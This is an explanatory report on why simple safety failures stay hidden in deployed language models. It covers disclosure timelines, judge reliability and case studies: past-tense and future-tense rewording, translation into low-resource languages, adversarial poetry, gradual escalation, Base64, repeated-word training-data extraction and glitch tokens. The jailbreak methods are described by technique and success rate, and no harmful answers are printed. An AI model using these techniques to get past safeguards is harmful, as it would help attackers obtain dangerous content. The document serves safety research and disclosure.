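# Why simple safety failures stay undiscovered in widely deployed AI models

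## What counts as a simple failure, and how long it stays hidden

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or "token". Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers try to prevent behaviour such as explaining how to make weapons, writing malicious software, or giving out private data. People keep finding ways around these limits. Many are found through long experiment or automated search, but some are so plain that anyone might have typed them by accident. A *simple safety failure* is unwanted behaviour that a user could trigger with a short, plain input, without special tools or expertise.

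Several such failures were present in widely used models for months or years before anyone reported them. An elaborate attack can stay hidden because few people could have built it, but that doesn't explain how a three-word request stays hidden.

### How a chat model refuses

Developers first train a chat model on an enormous quantity of text, which produces a model that will continue almost any passage, harmful or not. *Refusal training* comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In the basic version, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, add them to a larger set of ordinary questions and answers, and train the model to imitate all the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the penalty that this training reduces as the sum, over the tokens of each target answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The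 penalty contains no definition of harm, so the model has to generalise from the example refusals to harmful requests that are not in the training set. The paper cites earlier work which found that a training set with about 5 per cent refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts.

Developers have since refined what they train models to do. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", which rewards the model for giving a safe answer rather than for complying or refusing based on the user's apparent intent. The model can then answer a question about a dangerous microbe in general terms and leave out the recipe.

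A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, giving the developer a defence that does not depend on the chat model's own training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a two-stage version in which classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The system judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and it refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. The blocking threshold is a policy choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys some legitimate users but catches more harmful requests, though classifiers still miss some.

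A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak uses one technique to unblock a whole class of harmful requests. Many simple failures are jailbreaks, but not all. For example, a user who types a glitch token (a vocabulary entry that the model handles wrongly) may get nonsense back without asking for anything forbidden.

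Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate means little unless the reader knows who or what judged the answers and how many attempts the attacker had. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted a success only if the answer met the request, so a general account of what a botnet is did not count as instructions for building one. They tried 55 jailbreak prompts from online communities on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The average success rate was 68.5 per cent, and the best prompt reached 99.8 per cent. Looking only at the best version of an attack can also mislead. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that, in two families of attack, other versions succeeded on requests where the best version had failed. A developer who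 blocks only the best version may leave the model vulnerable to the others on those requests.

### Four measures of simplicity

One can measure how simple a failure is by the length of the input, the skill needed to use it, the number of attempts or the amount of computation, and these four measures often give different results.

A jailbreak prompt can be long and still take no skill to use. Shen and colleagues found that 1,405 jailbreak prompts circulating in 2022 and 2023 had a mean length of 555 tokens, 1.5 times that of ordinary prompts. In many, the model had to play a character free of all rules, but anyone could copy and paste them. Other jailbreaks are much shorter. The request that got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was three words long, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*.

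Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity separates two aspects of the skill an attacker needs. "Ease of weaponization" covers the effort and expertise needed to use a technique once the attacker has it, and "discoverability" covers how easily the attacker could get it. A technique may score high on one and low on the other.

The number of attempts matters because chat models answer with some randomness. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A request that works one time in twenty has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in twenty tries. A tester who tries it only once has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a refusal and moving on.

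*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend on computing to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking the weakest model in its weakest domain cost $24. Two of the models withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These figures cover the search for a jailbreak, so someone who is given the finished prompt pays almost nothing.

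A failure counts as simple if someone can trigger it with a short input, no expertise, a few tries and negligible expense. How hard the input was to find and how much harm it does don't affect whether the failure is simple. Anthropic, an interested party, reports that the Fable 5 bypass yielded one working demonstration of a software exploit, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

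### Easy to use, hard to find

A case from 2023 shows the widest gap between using a model and finding its failures. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). It did so for a while, then drifted into other text, some of it copied verbatim from its training data. One answer contained a real email address and phone number. According to the team's companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, more than 5 per cent of the output in the strongest configuration consisted of exact copies at least 50 tokens long. The team recovered over ten thousand training examples with about $200 of queries.

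The request was simple to type, but the output was hard to recognise as training data. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on an unrelated attack, and the team did not understand it until 31 July, when it found long stretches of the output in a public dataset. To check the results at scale, the researchers assembled about nine terabytes of web text and built a fast search index for it. Existing extraction methods had suggested that ChatGPT had memorised almost nothing. In early August several other researchers independently found the same trick, but Nasr and colleagues note that these researchers also failed to realise that the model was reproducing its training data.

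A person may see the behaviour weeks before anyone understands that it is a safety failure. This report therefore dates the first finding from the first known sighting, and also mentions when people later understood the failure, if that is on record.

### The timeline and its three lags

Five events make up the history of a failure: the release of the first affected model, the first finding, the report to the developer, publication and repair. The scheme comes from software security, where Rescorla used a similar one in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and warned that the events need not occur in a fixed order. *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists six events that could in principle occur in 720 orders. Simple causal rules, such as that a vendor must know of a flaw before preparing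 a fix, still leave 70. In machine learning, researchers have sometimes skipped the report to the developer. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) described a "zero notification paradigm", in which researchers tended to publish attacks without warning the developers, who learned of them only on publication.

Since the order of events varies, each lag needs its own start and end. The *discovery lag* runs from the release of the first affected model to the first known finding of the failure. The *disclosure lag* runs from that finding to publication. The *repair lag* runs from when the developer learns of the failure to when it has a working fix.

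In an invented case, a company releases a chat model called Larch on 1 March 2025. On 10 May a user discovers that a four-word request bypasses Larch's safeguards, and tells a few friends in a private chat group. On 1 July the company releases Larch 2, which has the same fault. A researcher who doesn't know about the chat group finds the request on 1 September and reports it on 15 September. The company releases a working fix on 15 November, and the researcher publishes on 1 December.

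| Lag | From the public record | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 184 days (1 March to 1 September) | 70 days (1 March to 10 May) |
| Disclosure | 91 days (1 September to 1 December) | 205 days (10 May to 1 December) |
| Repair | 61 days (15 September to 15 November) | 61 days |

The total from release to publication is 275 days in both columns. Because the private finder stayed silent, the record dates the discovery later within that period, which makes the failure look harder to find, and more promptly disclosed, than it was. Larch 2 can cause the opposite error. A researcher who tested only this newer model would count from 1 July and get a discovery lag of 62 days, which is shorter than the true one.

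The team reported the ChatGPT flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. The disclosure lag, counted from the first sighting, was 140 days. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so if that first version already had the fault, the discovery lag was at most 223 days. The repair lag is less certain. When 404 Media tried the request after publication, ChatGPT refused it, but a reporter for The Decoder could still produce the behaviour in a version of the model on Microsoft's Azure service. Lags can also be very short. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government knew of a report by Amazon researchers on how to get round its safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

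### Three states of knowledge

An unfixed failure is in one of three states: nobody has found it, a few people know of it, or it is public but still in the model. Discussions of "undiscovered" failures tend to conflate these states, although they need different remedies. If nobody has found the failure, more searching helps. If a few people know of it, they need a reason to report it. If it is already public, an engineer needs to fix it.

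A failure can be known to only a few people for a long time. Shen and colleagues traced one family of jailbreak prompts that took 142 days to spread from Discord, a chat platform whose groups are open by invitation, to the public forum Reddit. The delay seemed intentional, because members had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Responsible researchers also keep failures private, for better motives. Between 30 August and 28 November 2023, hardly anyone outside Nasr's team and OpenAI knew what the repeated word could do.

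Failures can also remain unfixed after they become public. The earliest of the five most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 had been online for more than 240 days. *PAST2HARM* (2026) tested three deployed models that accept images as well as text and found that rewording a harmful request into the past tense still worked, although the trick had been public since 2024.

The same flaw may also be fixed at one company and unfixed at another. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of an encrypted conversation from the pattern of network traffic. This is not a simple failure, but its disclosure is unusually well documented. The researchers notified 28 providers, starting in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered.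 When the paper was published in November, it made public a flaw that some companies had fixed and others had not. Repair time therefore has to be measured separately for each developer, because a single figure for the whole industry would mislead.

### Why the first finding is usually unknown

The date of the first finding is the least reliable of the five. Release and publication are public, and reporting a failure leaves at least an email, but someone who finds one privately may leave no record. Some finders keep quiet so they can keep using the trick, some do not recognise what they have seen, and some soon lose interest. In the data of Shen and colleagues, 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts did so only once, and nobody can count the finders who never posted. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study of secret software flaws, treats whether others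 already know of a flaw as a separate question from how long it stays hidden from the public.

Software security has kept records for decades, but its dates are often missing or unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 software flaws for which there was evidence of real attacks. They found a public disclosure date for 98 per cent of the flaws, a discovery date for only 362 (9.6 per cent), and no dates for when flaws were reported to the vendor. These 362 dates record when a distributor of the software learned of the flaw, and 192 of them cannot be the true dates of discovery because they fall after public disclosure.

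Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat an accurate date as the latest that the event it documents could have happened. Similarly, if only the publication date of a language model failure is known, the discovery lag can be no longer than the time from release to publication, provided the release date is that of the first model with the fault. The lag for the repeated-word failure, counted from ChatGPT's launch, is 223 days according to the chronology that Nasr's team published. Without that chronology, the figure would have been 363 days. The true lag would be shorter than 223 days if a user had triggered the same failure in the spring of 2023 and not reported it.

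## Harmful requests that succeed when reworded

In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, reported in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that many leading models refused a harmful request but answered it when it was reworded in the past tense. For example, a user who wants to pick a lock would ask how people used to pick locks. The researchers tested eight models, later added two more, and tried to fix the problem in one of them.

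### The past-tense experiment

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap and by then dated model, wrote 20 versions of each request as a question about the past, with some random variation. A request counted as a success if any of its 20 versions drew a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule that checks for stock refusal phrases each judged the answers separately. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

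| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |
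| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |

GPT-4o was two months old at the time. A single rewording of each request succeeded in 57 per cent of cases, so the repeated tries explain only part of the rise from 1 per cent to 88. If every try had an independent 57 per cent chance, 20 tries would have succeeded on practically every request, but they failed on 12 of the 100. Rewording evidently works immediately on some requests and hardly ever on others.

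For most models, rewording requests in the past tense worked almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain words that reveal their harmful intent in any tense. The method also worked less well on very specific requests, such as a poem praising a particular event, whereas models readily provided general know-how. By comparison, machine-optimised attack strings had a 1 per cent success rate on GPT-4o, as judged by Llama-3.

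The future-tense column is a control, since any change to the direct request might have worked. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the past tense clearly mattered, with a success rate of 53 per cent compared with 5 per cent for the future tense. On GPT-4o the future tense alone reached 61 per cent, so much of the effect there came from turning an order into a question about another time. On R2D2, a research model trained to withstand attacks, the two tenses hardly differed, and the Llama-3 judge scored the future tense higher. The instructions for future-tense rewording are hard to check because the paper's appendix prints the past-tense ones again in their place, presumably by mistake.

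The last two rows come from a later version of the paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They cover OpenAI's o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies, but putting requests in the past tense still worked for 84 per cent of them on one model and 78 per cent on the other. OpenAI had also put filters in front of these models. The filters stopped 78 per cent of the direct requests but only 27 per cent of the past-tense ones, although the researchers had not tried to get round them.

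### What the judges counted

The two model judges' results for GPT-4o differ by 23 points, mostly because the judges had different instructions. The Llama-3 judge could call an answer unsafe only if it gave specific details that answered the request. The GPT-4 judge rated answers from 1 to 10 on clarity, detail and how far they broke ethical or legal guidelines, so it could more easily give a high score to an answer that was improper but useless.

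*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such judges overrate answers. Five people graded 1,361 answers to harmful requests, and their grades were compared with those of automatic judges on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the requests had been put through one of 17 known jailbreaks. A judge that only checked whether the model had refused scored answers 0.48 too high on average. The judge with the instructions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave to GPT-4 scored them 0.15 too high. In the past-tense study, the rule that looks for refusal phrases also seems to have overcounted successes. It counted 34 per cent of *direct* requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while GPT-4 counted 1 per cent.

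The Llama-3 column is therefore safer to rely on. In that column, the attack's success rate still rises from 1 to 65 per cent for GPT-4o and from 0 to 25 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even these figures may overstate the attack's success on the o1 models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read the o1 answers and found that many were of little use to an attacker, such as general advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself.

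### A cheap repair and its price

The researchers tested whether further training could close the gap, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model on their own examples. They paired each of 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests with a one-line refusal, mixed these with ordinary conversations in various proportions, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixtures. They then tested it on the other 50 harmful requests and counted how many of 100 harmless requests on similar topics it wrongly refused.

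| Share of refusals in the new training data | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5 per cent of the training data, the attack stopped working altogether. This took only a few hundred examples, which an old model could write in minutes, so the gap was easy to close once somebody knew of it. But the repaired model was less useful, because it also refused more than a fifth of harmless borderline requests. Ordinary users would presumably notice this less, since few of their questions are borderline. With 2 per cent refusals, the model refused fewer harmless requests but the attack still sometimes worked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off.

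The experiment used the same rewording model, with the same instructions, to produce both the training and test questions. A repair that works on those questions may therefore have no effect on requests disguised in some other way.

### Before and after publication

The Decoder's *Researchers uncover an all too easy trick to bypass LLM safeguards* called it troubling that so obvious a flaw "went undetected for so long". It is uncertain how long that was. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the repair experiment dates from January 2024, six months before the paper. The first known example of the flaw also predates the paper. In April 2024, Mark Russinovich and colleagues published Crescendo, a jailbreak that leads up to a harmful question through several harmless ones. In one of their printed examples, the final question asks how people made a weapon "back then". Andriushchenko and Flammarion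 point this out in their paper and show that the final step often works alone.

Counted from January to April 2024, the weakness took less than three months to discover. If the first ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had the same weakness, which the study did not test, discovery took about 16 months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a month after the trick had appeared in print as part of a longer one.

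The past-tense weakness persisted in newer models after it was published. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 requests about crimes familiar in West Africa, from online fraud to home-made guns. They put each request in English and in Hausa, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours, and in several time frames. The models gave unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the present-tense requests, 84 per cent of the past-tense ones and 43 per cent of the future-tense ones. The 84 per cent is not comparable with GPT-4o's 88 per cent, because these models answered most of the requests even in the present tense, including mild ones such as how to cheat in an exam. The 24-point rise from present to past tense is a better measure of the effect of rewording. The effect was larger for GPT-5.1 in English, where safe answers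 fell from 62 per cent to 17 per cent.

In November 2026, *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reported a retest of the original 100 requests on 11 models, with one past-tense attempt per request. GPT-4o answered 52 per cent, close to its 57 per cent in 2024, while GPT-5 answered 56 per cent and o3 answered 65 per cent. These figures again depend on the judge, which saw only the answers and was told to mark as unsafe anything that someone could plausibly misuse. The results also include no success rate for direct requests, so part of each figure may be requests that the model would have answered in any form. But a strict judge can't explain why GPT-5's rates, scored by the same judge, were only 4 per cent for requests in cipher and 2 per cent for a well-known "developer mode" prompt. OpenAI seems to have dealt with these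 more conspicuous tricks but not with past-tense rewording.

Anthropic's 2026 models did better, though on a different test. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. Disguising the text in fixed ways succeeded in 0.17 per cent of some 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and in 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. Rewriting the request once as a persuasive appeal, without feedback or search, succeeded in 0.42 per cent of attempts on Fable 5 but in 7.63 per cent on its successor, Fable 5.1, so a newer release can be more vulnerable to rewording than the one before it.

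### Why refusal carries over to some wordings and not others

A year before the past-tense study, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) described this type of failure and named it "mismatched generalization". A model learns language from an enormous variety of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller and narrower set. It can therefore understand some inputs that its refusal training didn't cover, and it follows instructions in those inputs as it would any others. The paper's clearest example is Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like a random string of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned enough Base64 to read an encoded request and answer it. The researchers reasoned that refusal training had probably never included such requests.

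Wei and colleagues distinguished mismatched generalisation from "competing objectives", where a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, for example by ordering it to begin its answer with an enthusiastic yes. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests they took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They also argued that making models larger would not fix mismatched generalisation and might make it worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training has to cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem as overfitting, in which a model trained on limited safety data fits the patterns in those examples too closely.

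The theory predicts that there will be gaps but not where. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, but in their own tests it often failed to carry over from the present tense to the past. They guess that a model represents an idea similarly in English and Italian but differently in the present and past tenses, though they did not examine a model's internals to check.

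A second explanation doesn't depend on the input being unfamiliar. Questions about the past are very common and mostly innocent, so a model may recognise the question but treat it as history. The o1 models' reasoning summaries fit this account, because they often noted that a request might be harmful and then went ahead because it was historical. An experiment by Xu and colleagues also fits. They told the models to act as filters and rate whether a request would lead to harmful output. The filters let through 75 per cent of past-tense requests, against 2 per cent of requests hidden in computer code. GPT-5 gave one question about extortion the highest rating for harmlessness and cited its academic interest. The rewording instructions in *PAST2HARM* use the same association by allowing phrases that refer to archives and historical accounts.

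The repair experiment is compatible with both explanations, but the second better explains why the repair also led the model to refuse legitimate questions. If harmful questions look like historians' questions, a model that learns to refuse the harmful ones will also refuse some of the historians'. Developers have reason to worry about this, since 66 per cent of the 95 people surveyed by Xu and colleagues said that a model had at some time refused them a request they considered legitimate.

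### Rare languages

Models don't refuse harmful requests equally well in all languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the answers back for people to judge. Fewer than 1 per cent of the instructions succeeded in English, compared with 53 per cent in Zulu and 43 per cent in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try each instruction in four languages with little text online would have succeeded with 79 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for four languages with plenty (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi). Mismatched generalisation would predict this result if a model needs a fair amount of text in a language before the refusals it learned in English apply there.

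Many of the answers were poor. The judges could not understand 30 per cent of those in Zulu and about two thirds of those in Hmong, and left them out of the success rate. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result, most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent, including one on explosives that contained nothing anyone could act on. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found the same pattern for ciphers and rare languages in general, where refusals fell further than the quality of the answers would suggest. The paper adds that the danger could grow as models become more fluent in these languages. Past-tense questions avoid this problem because they are in ordinary English.

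Models have become more fluent since then, but the danger has not risen evenly with fluency. In tests by Said and Sani, GPT-5.1 still showed the old gap, giving safe answers to 45 per cent of requests in English and 31 per cent in Hausa. Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa, at 45 per cent against 37 per cent in English, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally badly in both. Said and Sani suspect that developers trained their models on the published attacks, which would mean that publishing them led to the improvement.

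The discovery lag was short in this case. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, and Yong and colleagues published in October, after telling the company. If the first version had the fault, the lag was at most seven months, or four counting from July, when Wei and colleagues listed translation among the ways around safety training. Other groups reported similar findings shortly after Yong's team. Since several groups found the failure within months of each other, it was probably not hard to find once anyone looked. However, GPT-3.5 or earlier models may have had it for longer.

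### Verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 short poems in English and Italian for *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. Each poem used imagery to present a harmful request and ended by asking the model to fulfil it. The researchers sent every poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. On average 62 per cent of the poems succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems, Claude Opus 4.1 answered 35 per cent and GPT-5 answered 10 per cent.

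The hand-written poems might have succeeded because the poets were skilled, so the team also had a model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. The average success rate rose from 8 per cent in prose to 43 per cent in verse. It rose from 10 to 72 per cent for DeepSeek's models, from 2 to 9 for OpenAI's and from 2 to 5 for Anthropic's. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered fewer harmful requests in verse than in prose. "Universal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, at least for two of the nine companies.

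Three language models judged these answers by majority vote. They were instructed to count "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, so a vague but willing answer could be marked unsafe. The paper acknowledges that such judges tend to overcount, but still presents its rates as a likely lower bound because its grading was conservative. That claim is hard to reconcile with the instructions. The comparison of verse with prose is more reliable than either rate alone, because the same judges graded both.

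The weakness to verse would also be harder to fix than the weakness to past-tense rewording. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), the same team attributes the effect of verse mainly to mismatched generalisation, but says that competing objectives probably play a part. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) looked for the feature of poetry that causes the effect and found that no single device was necessary or sufficient. A developer can add past-tense questions to the training data, but poetry is a loose set of features, some of which also appear in folk tales.

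The oldest dated model in the verse study is a version of Mistral Large from November 2024, which answered 85 per cent of the hand-written poems. The failure went unreported for at most a year in that model and at most three months in GPT-5, released in August 2025. These tests don't show whether the chat models of 2023 would also have answered poems. If they would have, the failure went unreported for far longer.

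### Escalation and the "vast class"

A user can also reword a request gradually, over several messages, so that each goes only slightly further than the last. In September 2024, a student on an AI safety course run by the training organisation BlueDot described a jailbreak of this kind in "A Poem Is All You Need". The student was trying out Meta's free WhatsApp assistant, which ran on Llama 3.1, and did not want to bother with the elaborate jailbreaks that others had posted online. Instead, the student asked for a harmless poem and then for a series of more intense versions. The assistant produced heavy profanity and, with further steps, sexual content and information about poisons. Sometimes it displayed an answer and then replaced it with a refusal, apparently because a second system was checking the output.

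The method also worked on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and the open model Mixtral 8x7B, though the student got only profanity from the last two. It failed on two Claude models and on the free version of Gemini. One person ran these trials, with no success rates and no independent judge. In a later experiment, *Automating Deception* (2025) compared requests for help with illegal activities with and without the preceding conversation. GPT-4o mini complied in 0.7 per cent of cases without that conversation and 33.5 per cent with it. The GPT-5 series showed a similar but weaker effect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near zero.

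The student learned only after finding the trick that Meta had already described it. Meta's Llama 3 paper briefly covers it as "gradually escalating violation", and Crescendo had publicly described a related method in April 2024. The discovery lag for Llama 3.1 was therefore zero or close to it. Although Meta knew of the weakness, a newcomer could still find it by chance in the product.

Small changes to the method, such as misspelling a forbidden word or agreeing on a substitute for it, made it work better, and some of them worked on their own. The student inferred from this that there is a "vast class of simple intuitive jailbreaks" that nobody has guarded against because nobody has found them. The inference has some support, since a person without expertise who quickly finds several working variants in a casual search has probably not found them all. But others already knew about the student's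 main find. It is good evidence that known failures go unfixed, but weaker evidence of how many are still unknown, because estimating that number requires knowing how often such easy finds are new.

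## Glitch tokens

*Glitch tokens are* tokens that a model handles wrongly, usually because they hardly occurred in its training. Unlike the possible rewordings of a request, the tokens in a model's vocabulary can all be listed, and recent open models have between about 32,000 and 262,000 of them. Anyone with access to a model can therefore look for glitch tokens by trying every token. Yet the first known glitch tokens went unreported for almost four years, and recent models still have them.

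### How a glitch token arises

A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary, so a model receives numbers rather than letters. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare word stays in several pieces.

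OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and kept the same vocabulary for GPT-3. Token 43,453 is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where members count upwards together, one number per post. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) reports that another member, davidjl123, posted there 163,477 times, and " davidjl" is also a token. These strings appeared often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to become single tokens.

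Developers then train the model on a different collection of text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, suggested that OpenAI had selected this text more strictly and left out sources such as forum threads, game logs and the back ends of online shops. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that starts out random, and learns a useful vector only if the token occurs in the training text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" hardly ever did, so its vector probably stayed close to its random starting value, which would make the token an almost arbitrary input when a user types the name.

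The model also has trouble writing such a token. To choose the next token, it computes a vector *h* and gives each token *i* a probability *pᵢ* proportional to exp(*eᵢ* · *h*), where *eᵢ* is the token's output vector. Whenever a different token is correct, training subtracts a small multiple of *pᵢh* from *eᵢ*, which makes token *i* less likely in similar contexts. Training also adds a multiple of *h* to an ordinary token's vector each time that token is correct, but a token that never occurs in the training data gets only the subtractions, so the model eventually gives it almost no probability.

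If this explanation is right, a model should have few glitch tokens when its tokenizer was built from the same text the model was trained on. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens in each of several models that share a vocabulary but were trained on different text.

| Vocabulary | Model | Training text, compared with the tokenizer's | Glitch tokens confirmed |
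|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Closer | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Further removed | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | Further removed | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same dataset | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Same dataset | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | Different | 178 of 993 |

The results fit the explanation well. They also show that a token can be a glitch in one model but not in another with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

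A single document can be enough to create such tokens. StarCoder2 is a code-writing model whose tokenizer data is public. Land and Bartolo traced several of its long tokens to one file that demonstrated the maximum length of Java variable names. GPT-2's vocabulary contains long runs of the characters "ÃÂ", a common sign of badly converted text. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* attributes the longest of them to a few dozen pages on archive.org.

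### A discovery made while looking for something else

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the tokens in January 2023 while working at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were developing a method that searches for the input most likely to make a model produce a chosen output. The method depends on related tokens having similar vectors, so they sorted the tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. The same few strange strings kept appearing, and most did not belong to the cluster being checked. Their vectors were close to the average of all the token vectors.

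The two researchers found little explanation on the web, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions gave stranger answers. It answered that it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words, and sometimes insulted the user. Its answers to the same prompt also varied, even at a setting that should have made them identical.

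Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Simple text matching ruled out all but a few thousand, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens. They classed 241 as "merely confused", mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". They classed the other 133, about 0.3 per cent of the vocabulary, as "truly weird".

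The strings' strangeness alone doesn't explain the failures. A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), tested three models by giving them examples of copying and then a new string to copy. GPT-J copied all 100 English words and all 100 random strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. It could copy nonsense when the tokenizer had split it into familiar pieces. The glitch tokens were close to the average token embedding in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 but unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL, so distance from the average is not a reliable warning sign.

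### Almost four years in a public file

GPT-2 already had glitch tokens, so they went undiscovered for about 47 months, from February 2019 to January 2023. The lag may have been shorter for " SolidGoldMagikarp", because Land and Bartolo did not confirm that token in GPT-2, and GPT-3 appeared in 2020, about two and a half years before the discovery. ChatGPT had been public for less than seven weeks when Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens in mid-January. This is only weak evidence that heavy use exposes such failures, because they started from the vectors and not from a chance conversation.

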